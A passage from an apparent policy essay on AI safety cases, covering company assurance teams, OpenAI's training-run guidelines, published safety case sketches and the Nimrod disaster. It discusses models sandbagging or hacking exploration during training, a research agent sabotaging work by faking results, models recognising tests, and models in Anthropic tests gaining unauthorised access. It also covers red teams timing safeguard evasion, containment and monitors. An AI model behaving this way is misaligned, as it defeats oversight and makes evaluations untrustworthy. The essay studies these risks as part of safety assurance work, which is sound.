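The safety case team also has to be permanent. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) stresses that assurance begins when development does and ends only when the developer retires the system. The first step is to define which parts of the world the developer is responsible for. If that boundary is too narrow, the safety case will omit some risks. In the Hugging Face incident, the test environment was one of those risks, and a team assembled shortly before each launch might never have examined it.

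### Why the authors need opponents

Many large companies, especially banks, divide this kind of work according to the "three lines" model promoted by the Institute of Internal Auditors. The first line is the staff who run the business and are responsible for the risks they create. The second is specialists who advise the first line on risk and challenge its decisions. The third is internal auditors, who check whether the other two are doing their jobs. They report to the board instead of to the managers whose work they inspect.

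At an AI developer, the engineers who train a model would write much of its safety case, because they know the model best. A separate safety group would look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case's claims. Auditors would check whether that group got the data it asked for and whether anyone acted on its objections.

One team could do all three jobs more cheaply, but people who have spent months on an argument tend to read ambiguous results as support for it. They may also badly want the launch to go ahead. An auditor who had helped design the tests would be judging their own work.

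Separation also has drawbacks. Critics in another department may not know enough about the AI model to find its most serious faults, and they rely on the people who wrote the safety case for information. People in each line of defense can also become less careful because they expect the next line to catch mistakes. Many banks had some version of the lines-of-defense model before the 2008 financial crisis and still took on risks they did not understand.

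### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that include most of these roles. They apply to frontier reinforcement learning, in which the company trains its most capable models by rewarding good results. 卜 reports that staff have to finish a structured safety argument before such a run starts or continues. The argument has to cover three things:

- **Alignment training.** Staff and automated tools check the training data and the way the company scores the model's answers. AI agents look for flawed exercises in which a model could get a high score by cheating. Staff also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
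- **Containment.** The company secures both the sandbox and the computers it runs on, and testers keep trying to break out. It stores records of what its agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** Monitors have to catch the known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically.

Once the argument is written, someone who didn't write it prepares a dissent report that identifies any flaws and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. Internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is valid. If a new finding, such as a security hole,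 might invalidate the case, the company has to activate a plan for pausing every affected run.

The dissent report is probably the most useful of these steps for building expertise, because it gives somebody a reason to practise attacking safety cases, and the training team's replies show which attacks work. Its independence depends on who writes it. A colleague who shares a manager with the authors and will need their goodwill on the next project is less free to criticise than someone from another department.

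The three leaders' vetoes provide less protection than their number suggests if the leaders all rely on the same information. Suppose each leader would notice a serious flaw half the time. If they notice it independently, the chance that at least one does is seven in eight. But if they all rely on the same briefing, and the briefing omits the flaw half the time, that chance is at most one in two. Giving the leaders the full dissent report alongside the authors' summary would help.

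OpenAI also wants the leaders responsible for a run to answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, with both counting in their performance reviews. That would give the people with the most influence over the schedule a personal reason to take the case seriously. It could also give them a reason to play incidents down, especially if a leader who reports a problem and delays a run gets no better a review than one who reports nothing.

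Automatic pauses are a useful safeguard because they do not depend on a junior employee persuading an executive to pause. But an engineer can acknowledge an alert without understanding it, especially when tired and handling many alerts in one night.

Under the guidelines, researchers would also investigate why a model misbehaved by rerunning parts of its training with selected changes, and employees could ask to see the original records. OpenAI would publish its conclusions when the investigation ended. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data for another model or grading its answers. Otherwise, an error in one safety case could carry over into the next model unnoticed.

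### What was in force by November

In September OpenAI described these as early guidelines that it was still putting into practice. Its post of 18 November divides the company's safeguards into three stages: research, use by staff, and release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, and a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

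An auditor could check the 35-second limit with a stopwatch, but it is much harder, and requires expertise, to find out whether a dissent report was honest or whether a leader felt free to use a veto.

OpenAI seems able to stop its own work. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and expanded monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI said its largest planned run remained on hold while it used smaller runs to look for more evidence of alignment. In September it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

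These decisions slowed OpenAI down while it was racing its competitors, so they are better evidence than any published procedure. It is unclear whether a safety team forced them or executives chose them after a public embarrassment. The August pause followed the Hugging Face incident and early signs that a coming model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. A safety team has much less power if it can stop a run only when the chief executive already wants to stop it.

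### The reported breakup of the Preparedness team

OpenAI had a dedicated team for catastrophic risks years before it published these guidelines. In its first safety framework, the company promised "a dedicated team to oversee technical work" (quoted by thezvi in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*). The Preparedness team was to explore the limits of what models could do, run evaluations and write up the results. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness. The duties, which SiliconANGLE (2025) said included developing threat models and running capability tests, covered much of the evidence that a safety case needs.

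The new head, Dylan Scandinaro, came from Anthropic in February 2026. On 17 August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team during a restructuring before its planned stock market listing (Goryachev, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*). Senior staff in several other teams took over testing for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI's heads of safety systems and ethics had also left, as had two other people with senior safety experience, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

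Spreading the work across teams is not necessarily a mistake. BP also moved most of its offshore safety case work out of a central team, but the groups that took it over still had to convince an outside regulator that could refuse the case. The Preparedness team was one of OpenAI's internal checks. When its members join teams that build or sell products, their new managers may have reasons to want reassuring results.

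Goryachev, who advises organisations on AI governance, also expects the work itself to get worse. He thinks that people put off a task with no dedicated owner to meet deadlines that someone is responsible for, and that specialists' skills fade quickly without practice. This is plausible, though his main evidence is his own business experience. OpenAI announced its two-week training pause the day after the Financial Times story and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra the following month, so the company could evidently still act on bad test results. It is too early to know whether the tests will get worse.

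### When critics leave or lose their jobs

Around the time OpenAI published its guidelines, it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, Korbak as the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

OpenAI said it fired the researchers over a breach of trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking a story to the press and say they followed the company's working norms. They say, for example, that Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email because the IT department had not removed her access to an executive's inbox, and that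 she reported this within minutes. They also say that rules for working with outsiders on the incident were still being developed at the time, and that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

An outsider can't settle who is right about the individual cases. But the dissent report depends on people willing to tell powerful colleagues that they are wrong, and those people will have noticed the firings, whatever the reasons for them. If employees can't tell which conduct led to the dismissals, the cautious ones will avoid anything that might have, including legitimate criticism. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, sees the firings as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. OpenAI could reduce the damage by stating clearly what staff may tell outside safety organisations, as Korbak and colleagues ask, and by keeping its promise to give independent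 evaluators access similar to employees'.

OpenAI also lost David Robinson, who had worked there for three and a half years and led the safety reports for 12 launches. He resigned and published an essay arguing that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Unlike most outside critics, he had assembled these documents against a deadline himself. He blames the company's culture and does not think one more rule would fix it. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

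Good records would limit the damage from such departures. The reasoning behind 12 launch reports helps whoever writes the thirteenth, but only if Robinson and his colleagues wrote down which doubts they considered and why they dismissed them. Finished reports usually leave out these details.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published some of its internal disagreement. In October 2025 it released a pilot report, written by its staff, on sabotage risk, the risk that a model would act on its own against the company's or users' interests in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe. The report rated this risk as very low but not completely negligible. METR and an internal team that stress-tests Anthropic's alignment work reviewed the report. Both agreed with the rating but disputed some of the evidence and reasoning behind it.

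This resembles the first two lines of the three lines model, with an outside reviewer added. Publishing the objections is particularly helpful because researchers at other companies and in government can learn from them. The objections also show that a reviewer may accept a conclusion while rejecting part of the argument for it, which an official who records only whether a case passed would miss. If the reviewers have their own reasons for agreeing, the next version should include those reasons, since future reviewers may not share them.

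By August 2026 Anthropic had produced a 186-page report. The company said its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in the report were followed, Axios reported a few days later, when OpenAI announced its own pause. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends on people and software applying the safeguards. In one set of Anthropic's tests, models gained unauthorised access to other systems after someone accidentally gave them internet access they weren't supposed to have at that stage. A safety case can describe a sandbox perfectly and still fail because one setting is wrong. People have to inspect the systems themselves to find such errors.

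### Google DeepMind's capability triggers

Google DeepMind is one of the twelve developers that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists as having published frontier safety policies by December 2025. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. In September 2025, the company extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of models that reach the levels for AI research and development, because such models could cause harm without being released.

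OpenAI's guidelines call for a safety case for every frontier reinforcement learning run, whereas DeepMind's framework calls for one when a model reaches certain capability levels. DeepMind's approach focuses effort on the most dangerous models, but its staff would get less practice while models remained below those levels, and their first full review might concern a model that was already dangerous. A company could avoid this by holding practice reviews of weaker models. DeepMind researchers did something similar in 2025 when they published tests designed to support the argument that a model is incapable of scheming, or secretly working against its developer.

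### Would a legal duty build better teams?

All three companies developed these practices without a law that required safety cases. This weakens the premise that companies will create assurance teams only if they have a legal duty, at least for the richest developers. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the industry. Twenty companies had agreed to publish safety policies under commitments first made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. According to METR, twelve had published one by December 2025. A published policy does not show that anybody works full time on carrying it out.

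A legal duty to produce safety cases might do more to preserve teams than to create them. The breakup of OpenAI's Preparedness team is a useful test because the company already had related legal duties. Its Frontier Governance Framework, designed to meet Californian and European law, commits it to writing down why a model's risks are acceptable and what could make that justification fail, which is some of the work a full safety case requires. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. The laws were in effect before August 2026 but did not keep the team together, though they may have helped ensure that someone continued the testing.

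A duty to submit a safety case would probably guarantee that some employees write one, but a government that wants a lasting team has to regulate the team as well. Britain does this in nuclear power, where a standard site licence condition requires operators to keep enough suitable staff and to assess in advance how any reorganisation might affect safety. A similar rule for AI would have made OpenAI explain who would challenge its test results once the Preparedness team had gone. The rule could require only notice to the regulator and a short written assessment.

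Governments can also get such commitments without new legislation. When OpenAI restructured, state attorneys general obtained promises about how it would make safety and security decisions, and the company's non-profit parent kept control of those decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that the non-profit must therefore answer for the handling of the Hugging Face incident. The arrangement makes a named body responsible, but the incident shows that this does not by itself give safety staff the power to stop a test.

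A duty to submit safety cases could also lead companies under a deadline to hire the wrong people, such as writers who are good at satisfying regulators or consultants who take what they learn to the next client. Offshore operators relied heavily on consultants at first, though many later did so less. AI developers already employ people who understand their models, but those people might return to research after the first few filings. They would then leave the safety case to a compliance department that can describe the tests without being able to tell when one has failed.

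Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, raises a different problem with requiring safety cases before going ahead. If an alarming result can halt a release, a company has a reason to avoid the tests most likely to produce one, such as difficult hacking exercises. Westover also expects the pressure to keep going to turn safety cases into a formality. The incentive to avoid tests applies equally to an internal rule like OpenAI's, under which new findings can trigger a pause. It can be reduced if someone outside the training team decides which tests to run, and if missing tests count against the safety case.

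On balance, the evidence suggests that a safety case requirement would have limited benefits inside companies. It may spread assurance work to companies that now do little of it, and may make that work harder to abandon. But it's unlikely to make a company listen to its critics unless it also protects them and gives them some power.

### How to tell capacity from paperwork

A regulator that visited a developer could ask for evidence that is hard to produce just for the visit.

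| What to ask for | A sign of real capacity | A sign of paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| The first draft and the final version | The conclusion, the safeguards or the schedule changed | Only the wording changed |
| Past dissent reports | They contain specific objections, and some won | The same mild concerns appear each time |
| The dates on the files | Work began before the company fixed the launch date | The authors started after the decision |
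| The critics' later careers | Some won promotion or chose to do the job again | Most left, or asked for other work |
| A list of the authors | The company's own engineers wrote the main arguments | Consultants or an AI model wrote most of it |

None of these signs is conclusive. A company whose models are fairly safe may have few successful objections, and people leave jobs for many reasons. An unused veto is especially hard to interpret, as was the British offshore regulator's record of no refusals. It might mean that teams fix problems before leaders see them, or that leaders never say no. The regulator could find out by asking for examples of runs that teams delayed or redesigned because they expected a veto.

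The records also need checking. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that outsiders currently can't confirm that the system a developer tested is the one people use, or that a transcript of a test is complete. Software makers partly solve this problem by publishing a digital fingerprint of each component so that anyone can detect a substitution. A developer could do the same for its models and test records when it signs a safety case, which would make the records hard to alter without detection after an accident.

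A simple exercise would test both the company's staff and its records. The regulator picks a safety case from a year ago and gives it to an engineer who joined the company after it was finished. Without contacting the original authors, the engineer has to find the evidence for three important claims, rerun one of the tests and explain why the company dismissed the most serious objection. At a company with the capacity to do this, it might take an engineer a few days. If the engineer can't do it at all, the company lost its expertise when the authors left.

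## Using draft safety cases to find missing evidence

A company can't put evidence into a safety case if nobody has that evidence, however good its safety team is. One premise of the argument for early safety cases is that drafting them exposes missing evidence and so creates demand for research. This premise is easier to check than most of the others, because researchers have published draft AI safety cases since 2024 and said which parts they could not support. In the later AISI post, Buhl and colleagues distinguish sketches, which are best guesses at the argument for a particular system, from templates, which are rough arguments that a developer can fill in for its own system.

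### How to draft one

The method has five steps:

1. State the top claim, such as "this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk".
2. Split the claim until each part is narrow enough to test.
3. Attach whatever evidence exists to each narrow claim.
4. Mark what is missing or doubtful, and leave a visible blank where there is no evidence at all.
5. Rank the gaps by how much of the argument depends on them.

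Splitting claims is the hardest step. In their hacking template, Goemans and colleagues either divide a claim into parts or replace it with a similar claim that is easier to test. A division can leave something out, and a replacement can differ from the original in a way that matters. In most cases, the template therefore includes a side-claim that the parts cover the whole or that the replacement is close enough. Many of the gaps are in these side-claims, which a developer that published only its test scores would never have to write down.

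### Working through the hacking template

The first gap in the hacking template is in its list of scenarios. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so a developer may not know about the scenario that matters most. To address this, Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities. A full safety case could have a similar gap. It would combine the cyber argument with others, such as one about biological weapons, and the total risk could be too high even if each individual risk were acceptable.

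The exercises that stand in for a real attack come in two sets, one on finding weaknesses and one on exploiting them. For example, a model might have to identify which of several files contains a weakness. Separate scores may not capture real ability, because an attacker combines skills and a model might help more with the combination than you would expect from either score.

The developer can then have people attempt the exercises with the model's help, or have the model attempt them by itself as an agent. An attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that hacks better than the attacker could by chatting with the model, so a developer that tests only conversations might miss the larger danger. Nobody knows how many different set-ups a developer needs to test.

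Finally, the developer has to show that a low score means low ability. For the most demanding scenarios, Goemans and colleagues want testers to give the model tools such as a web browser, build software around it and fine-tune it on good examples. They also want testers to keep improving these aids on a set of practice exercises until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further effort brings little improvement.

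The model might still underperform deliberately. Goemans and colleagues offer the fine-tuning as evidence against this too, because they think a model could resist fine-tuning only after a sudden jump in ability. However, fine-tuning can also fail for ordinary reasons: the examples may suit the model badly, or the model may not apply what it learned to new exercises. Doubts about the fine-tuning therefore weaken both the claim that the testers tried hard enough and the claim that the model did not deliberately underperform.

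### Ranking the gaps

Suppose a developer is deciding which gap to work on. It tests four scenarios, each with its own two sets of exercises, and runs every set in two ways, which gives 16 results.

| Gap | Results in doubt | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| The method used in every test may not draw out full ability | 16 | A better method, then all the tests again |
| Nobody measured how apprentices perform in one scenario | 4 | A study with volunteers |
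| One set of exercises is unrealistic | 2 | New exercises |
| The list omits a dangerous scenario | 0 | Someone has to think of it, then test it |

The top claim holds only if every part holds, so any one of these gaps leaves it unproved. Counting the existing results that each gap affects is a reasonable guide to where research would help most, but an omitted scenario scores zero because no test covers it. The developer should also ask whether the top claim would still hold if the doubt were justified. A fuller ranking would include the likelihood of each doubt and the cost of investigating it, as in the scoring method that Barrett and colleagues propose for reviewers.

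Goemans and colleagues end with five requests for research:

- tests that match particular scenarios, with better data on how much models help real people
- a systematic way to answer defeaters and decide which matter most
- a broader account of how AI helps attackers, covering the number and scale of attacks and AI systems that attack on their own
- a way to attach probabilities to claims and carry them through the argument
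- ways to cope with never being sure that an analysis is complete, which they think may be the core challenge for AI safety cases

### When safeguards replace inability

Once a model has a dangerous capability, the developer has to base its safety argument on safeguards instead. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes both kinds of safety case for misuse. A month later, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) worked through one based on safeguards. Its main claim is that, with safeguards in place, an AI assistant does not raise the expected harm from misuse above a set limit.

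Their imaginary developer pays a "red team" to get answers to a list of harmful requests and records how long it takes them to evade the safeguards. The developer then estimates

yearly risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The risk the assistant adds is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. Safeguards reduce the chance of success by making attacks take longer. If an attacker would need t weeks to reach a given chance of success with an unguarded model, and evading the safeguards takes E weeks, the attacker needs t + E weeks to reach the same chance with the guarded model.

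As a hypothetical example, suppose half of would-be attackers would spend at least four weeks on an attempt, a quarter at least six and one in 20 at least ten. Without safeguards, the model gives them a good chance of success after four weeks. If evading the safeguards adds six weeks, the share who persist long enough falls from a half to one in 20, a drop of 90 per cent. If the red team was slower than real attackers and evasion adds only two weeks, the share falls to a quarter, a drop of 50 per cent.

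The red team can measure the evasion time, at least roughly. Nobody can easily measure how long attackers are willing to spend, so Clymer and colleagues rely on experts' estimates. This is the weakest part of their argument. They cite expert judgement as evidence in seven places, and in four of those it is the only evidence. They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, although they think an uncertain model is generally better than none.

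The argument also works only for slow attacks. In one simulation, someone finds a trick that defeats all the safeguards at once, and the risk takes three months to pass the limit, so a developer that responds within one month would be in time. The same developer would be too late to stop an attack that needs only a handful of requests over a few days. Clymer and colleagues leave such attacks to future research. They also ask for reliable tests that are not so cautious that they "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

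One of their supporting claims has already weakened. In May 2025 they argued that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. At least one newer model often considers whether it is being tested, so a developer making this claim today would need new evidence. Their other reason for discounting the danger was that a model with bad goals probably wouldn't want to help amateur attackers, which does not depend on the model's ability.

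### When the model itself may be the danger

In November 2024, Roger Grosse of Anthropic published three sketches of how to argue that a model with sophisticated strategic abilities would be safe to deploy even though it might be capable of sabotage. One sketch relied on control, another on the incentives that training gives a model, and the third on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Grosse said that none of them fully dealt with the risk of sabotage, according to the forum post *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*.

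In the interpretability sketch, researchers look for "features of high concern", patterns of internal activity that represent something like an intention to carry out a harmful plan. If these patterns appear more than a handful of times while the model is in use, the developer withdraws it and goes back to a weaker one. In *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find these patterns. By definition they hardly ever occur in ordinary use, but the usual automated method of interpreting a pattern requires examples of it. A search that finds nothing could mean that the model has no such intention, or that nobody recognised it. Grosse offered the sketches as candidates for discussion, and Goldowsky-Dill's question raises the specific problem of how to recognise a dangerous pattern that researchers have rarely or never seen.

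Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, went into far more detail six months later. Their main claim is that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company won't sabotage the work, for instance by faking results, although it could. The developer trains the agent through debates. Two AI systems argue about a question, a judge decides who is right, and training rewards them accordingly. If honesty is the best strategy, they should learn to be honest. The argument has four parts:

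- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
- An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers most of the time.
- It stays that way in use, because the training continues.
- The setting can tolerate the mistakes that remain.

The fourth part is a calculation. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in one run and one in 1,000 is bad, which gives ten bad actions on average. If successful sabotage takes 50, the agent is unlikely to manage it in one run, even if it makes each bad action as harmful as possible. But if it could coordinate across five runs, it would average 50 bad actions in total. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues would therefore keep the agent in a data centre with no outside connection and reset everything after each run of perhaps 12 hours.

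Their argument is weakest in the first part. A model might avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Its scores would level off, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it had learned to debate as well as it could. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues say they don't know how to rule this out robustly and call it a major gap. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's rewards hardly fall, it probably wasn't holding back.

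They also left two evidence boxes blank. One is for evidence that exploration hacking is the main way training could go wrong, a view they call mostly a hunch. The other is for evidence that small errors in the debaters' probabilities don't change the final answer. They asked for better debate rules, experiments with people and current models, and models deliberately trained to hack exploration so that researchers could test remedies. They also wanted ways to extend the argument to settings where a single mistake could be disastrous, and a better understanding of how far honest answers lead to safe actions.

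### Did anyone do the research?

In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (April 2025) explained how AISI planned to turn its sketches into a research programme. The alignment team would use them to find the subproblems that matter, then fund as many attempts at each as possible. The debate sketch became the basis of the alignment section of AISI's May 2025 research agenda.

In July 2025, AISI and its partners launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million. That was a large sum for a field in which the biggest philanthropic funder had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By February 2026,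 when AISI announced the first 60 grants, the fund had grown to £27 million, or an average of about £450,000 per project.

It is harder to say how many of these grants address the gaps in the sketch. AISI described three as examples. Two physicists at Stanford are developing a training method whose results are easier to predict, which is somewhat relevant to whether training produces the result a developer thinks it does. LawZero, a non-profit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, somewhat like a debate. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying the incentives and rules around AI systems. None of the three is mainly about exploration hacking, although some of the other 57 may be. AISI also welcomed proposals on questions it had not listed, so some researchers probably got money for work they already wanted to do.

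The funding has not continued on the same scale. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* told applicants in early 2026 that the institute expected to reopen the fund that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants. A safety case sketch can attract researchers to a problem, but a single funding round may not keep them working on it.

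At least one of the requested tests now exists. The alignment team had asked for models that deliberately hack exploration. Eleven months later, in April 2026, *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reported on models trained to resist reinforcement learning in this way, though the request may not have prompted the paper. The researchers could then try to overcome the resistance. The models were small by current standards, with 14 billion parameters, and a monitor could catch them by reading their written reasoning. Because the researchers trained the behaviour in, it is still unknown whether a model would develop it by itself, and a safety case would need that answer.

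The hacking template has a mixed record. The methods that Barrett and colleagues proposed for ranking defeaters and combining probabilities address two of its five requests. AISI's auditing game addressed the doubt about deliberate underperformance but didn't settle it, and there is still no way to show that a list of scenarios is complete. Goemans and colleagues had noticed the gap concerning AI systems that attack on their own, but in November 2024 they called such capabilities speculative and had no way of knowing how urgent the gap would become. The Hugging Face incident came less than two years later.

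### Would people have found these gaps anyway?

Most of the problems identified in the debate safety case sketch were already known. Researchers described one of them, false arguments that neither debater can refute, in 2020, five years before the sketch. UK AISI's alignment team acknowledges in its May 2025 agenda that the problems on its list are not new, but says the sketch adds precision by showing what researchers have to solve and what they may assume while solving it. For example, a researcher working on debate rules can assume that someone else will deal with exploration hacking, and vice versa, so the two can work in parallel.

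Drafting a safety case can also change a team's priorities. In the discussion below the agenda, a team member wrote that the exercise had made exploration hacking seem like a larger part of the problem than before. This is only one person's impression, but it is the kind of effect we would expect if the premise is right. Another reader doubted that debate would work at all but still expected the subproblems to be useful.

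A more serious worry is that drafting favours whatever is easy to measure. Splitting a claim until each part is testable rewards people for choosing parts they know how to test. AISI's team chose to start with honesty partly because it is easier to define precisely than other aspects of alignment. The team also warned applicants to its fund that some topics had more detailed questions because its staff and collaborators had worked on them, not because those topics were more important. A funder skimming such a list could easily miss the warning.

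Blank boxes are a partial remedy. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues couldn't support their claim about exploration hacking, but they kept it in the diagram with nothing under it. Readers can therefore see that something is missing, even if no one knows how to measure it. But this works only if the drafter recognises that a claim is needed, so the diagram won't reveal dangers the drafter has overlooked.

### What researchers think of the exercise

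Experts disagree about whether drafting a safety case improves people's thinking. Joshua Clymer, who worked on the misuse example, expects safety cases to help mostly by making researchers think more clearly. He says working on them drew his attention to failures that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. For example, if a model turns hostile in one conversation in a million, a developer that tests 10,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. In 100 million conversations with the public, it would happen about 100 times. But Clymer thinks most people could do more good through ordinary alignment or control research at an AI company.

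Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, believes writing a safety case is likely to harm researchers' judgement, because it makes them look for reasons why a model is safe. He also worries about tests that would count towards a safety case if the model passed but would not change anyone's behaviour if it failed. He would rather researchers collected evidence of danger.

His criticism applies more to finished safety cases than to sketches. Goemans and colleagues had no product to launch, so they could list faults in their own argument without delaying anyone. An engineer drafting a case for a model due out next month has a reason to fill each gap with whatever evidence is available. A company could reduce this pressure by asking for the list of gaps before anyone has proposed a release date, and by deciding in advance which results would stop the project.

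### Does this require a law?

Researchers wrote all of these drafts voluntarily, and a government can pay for more of them without regulating anyone. But a legal duty might still expose gaps that outsiders can't find, because they have to guess how a company trains, tests and uses its models. Bowman (2025), discussing Anthropic's pilot risk report in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, found that working on real deployments revealed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. But Anthropic wrote that report voluntarily too, as practice for obligations it might later have under its own policy (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*). A law would matter mainly for developers that would otherwise not do such work or would keep the results to themselves.

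If a developer sends its safety case to a regulator in confidence, the regulator learns what evidence is missing, but the mathematicians and computer scientists who might supply it do not. AISI planned from the start to publish its sketches where possible, so that anyone could criticise or build on them. A law could similarly require each developer to publish the claims it could not support, with security details removed, even if the rest of the safety case stays secret.

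## How a weak safety case can mislead the people who rely on it

Gaps in a safety case are useful to researchers who read it closely, but most people who depend on a safety case never see its gaps. A minister or a customer may learn only that the document exists, or that someone approved it. If this makes them more confident than the evidence justifies, the result is false assurance. That takes both a weak document and somebody who trusts it, and it can come about in four ways:

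- The authors look for support and not for flaws, a habit known as confirmation bias. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.
- Readers take length for rigour. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, said that British military safety cases were often long in order to justify an invoice or have a "thud factor".
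- Decision-makers read only the conclusion, which may be much more confident than the pages behind it.
- People relax other safeguards because a safety case exists, as when a developer cuts back its monitoring.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave's official inquiry published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. The review's summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during mid-air refuelling and met a hot duct. Changes to the aircraft in about 1969, 1979 and 1989 had created the danger. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no system for putting it out.

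The aircraft's safety case was the first for a type that had been flying for more than 30 years. It took almost four years to write, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost over £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

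Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The categories overlapped, and Hazard H73, the risk of a fire started by the hot duct, was in both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the company's reports, and the ministry's team signed it off without reading them carefully. The team then had to judge the outstanding risks and classified H73 as "Tolerable".

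The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods had no part in this, and Haddon-Cave says very few of them knew a safety case existed. In November 2004 a duct of the same kind ruptured on another Nimrod, which should have been a warning. But almost everyone involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for so long, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss, but it doesn't follow that the bad one caused it. The design flaws were decades old, and the ministry would probably have lost the aircraft even if it had never asked for a safety case. The earlier model with made-up numbers counted only harm that would not have happened without the document, and by that measure Nimrod is weaker evidence against early safety cases than it first appears. But the bad safety case wasted the best opportunity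 to find the flaws, and it gave anyone who might have looked again a reason to think experts had already done so.

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable". He recommended that the armed forces write shorter ones themselves, with help from crews and maintainers, and rename them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. The new name does not seem to have caught on. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual for military aircraft, still calls them safety cases but includes a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on Nimrod.

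### What practice could have fixed

Requiring safety cases early is meant to remedy inexperience. Based on Haddon-Cave's findings, the Nimrod failures can be roughly divided into those that came from inexperience and those that came from incentives, though he did not divide them this way himself.

| What went wrong | Likely cause | Would practice help? |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of fact, analysis and risk classification | Inexperience, made worse by rushing | Yes, given enough time |
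| A fairly junior person ran the project for the ministry with too little supervision | Both | Partly |
| BAE Systems hid how much work it had left undone | Incentives | No |
| QinetiQ signed off reports it had not read | Mostly incentives | No |
| Almost everyone assumed that the aircraft was safe | Thirty years of flying it | No, and it could make things worse |

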